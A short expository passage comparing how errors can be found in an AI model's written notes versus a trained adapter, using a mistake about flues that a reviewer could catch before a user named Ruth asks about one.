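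If the company kept the same base model and stopped all updates, most of these differences would disappear. It could test each assistant once, and the results would stay valid. But if the notes and the adapter contained the same mistake about flues, a reviewer might find it by reading the notes before Ruth asked about one, whereas finding it in the adapter would require questioning the assistant about flues.
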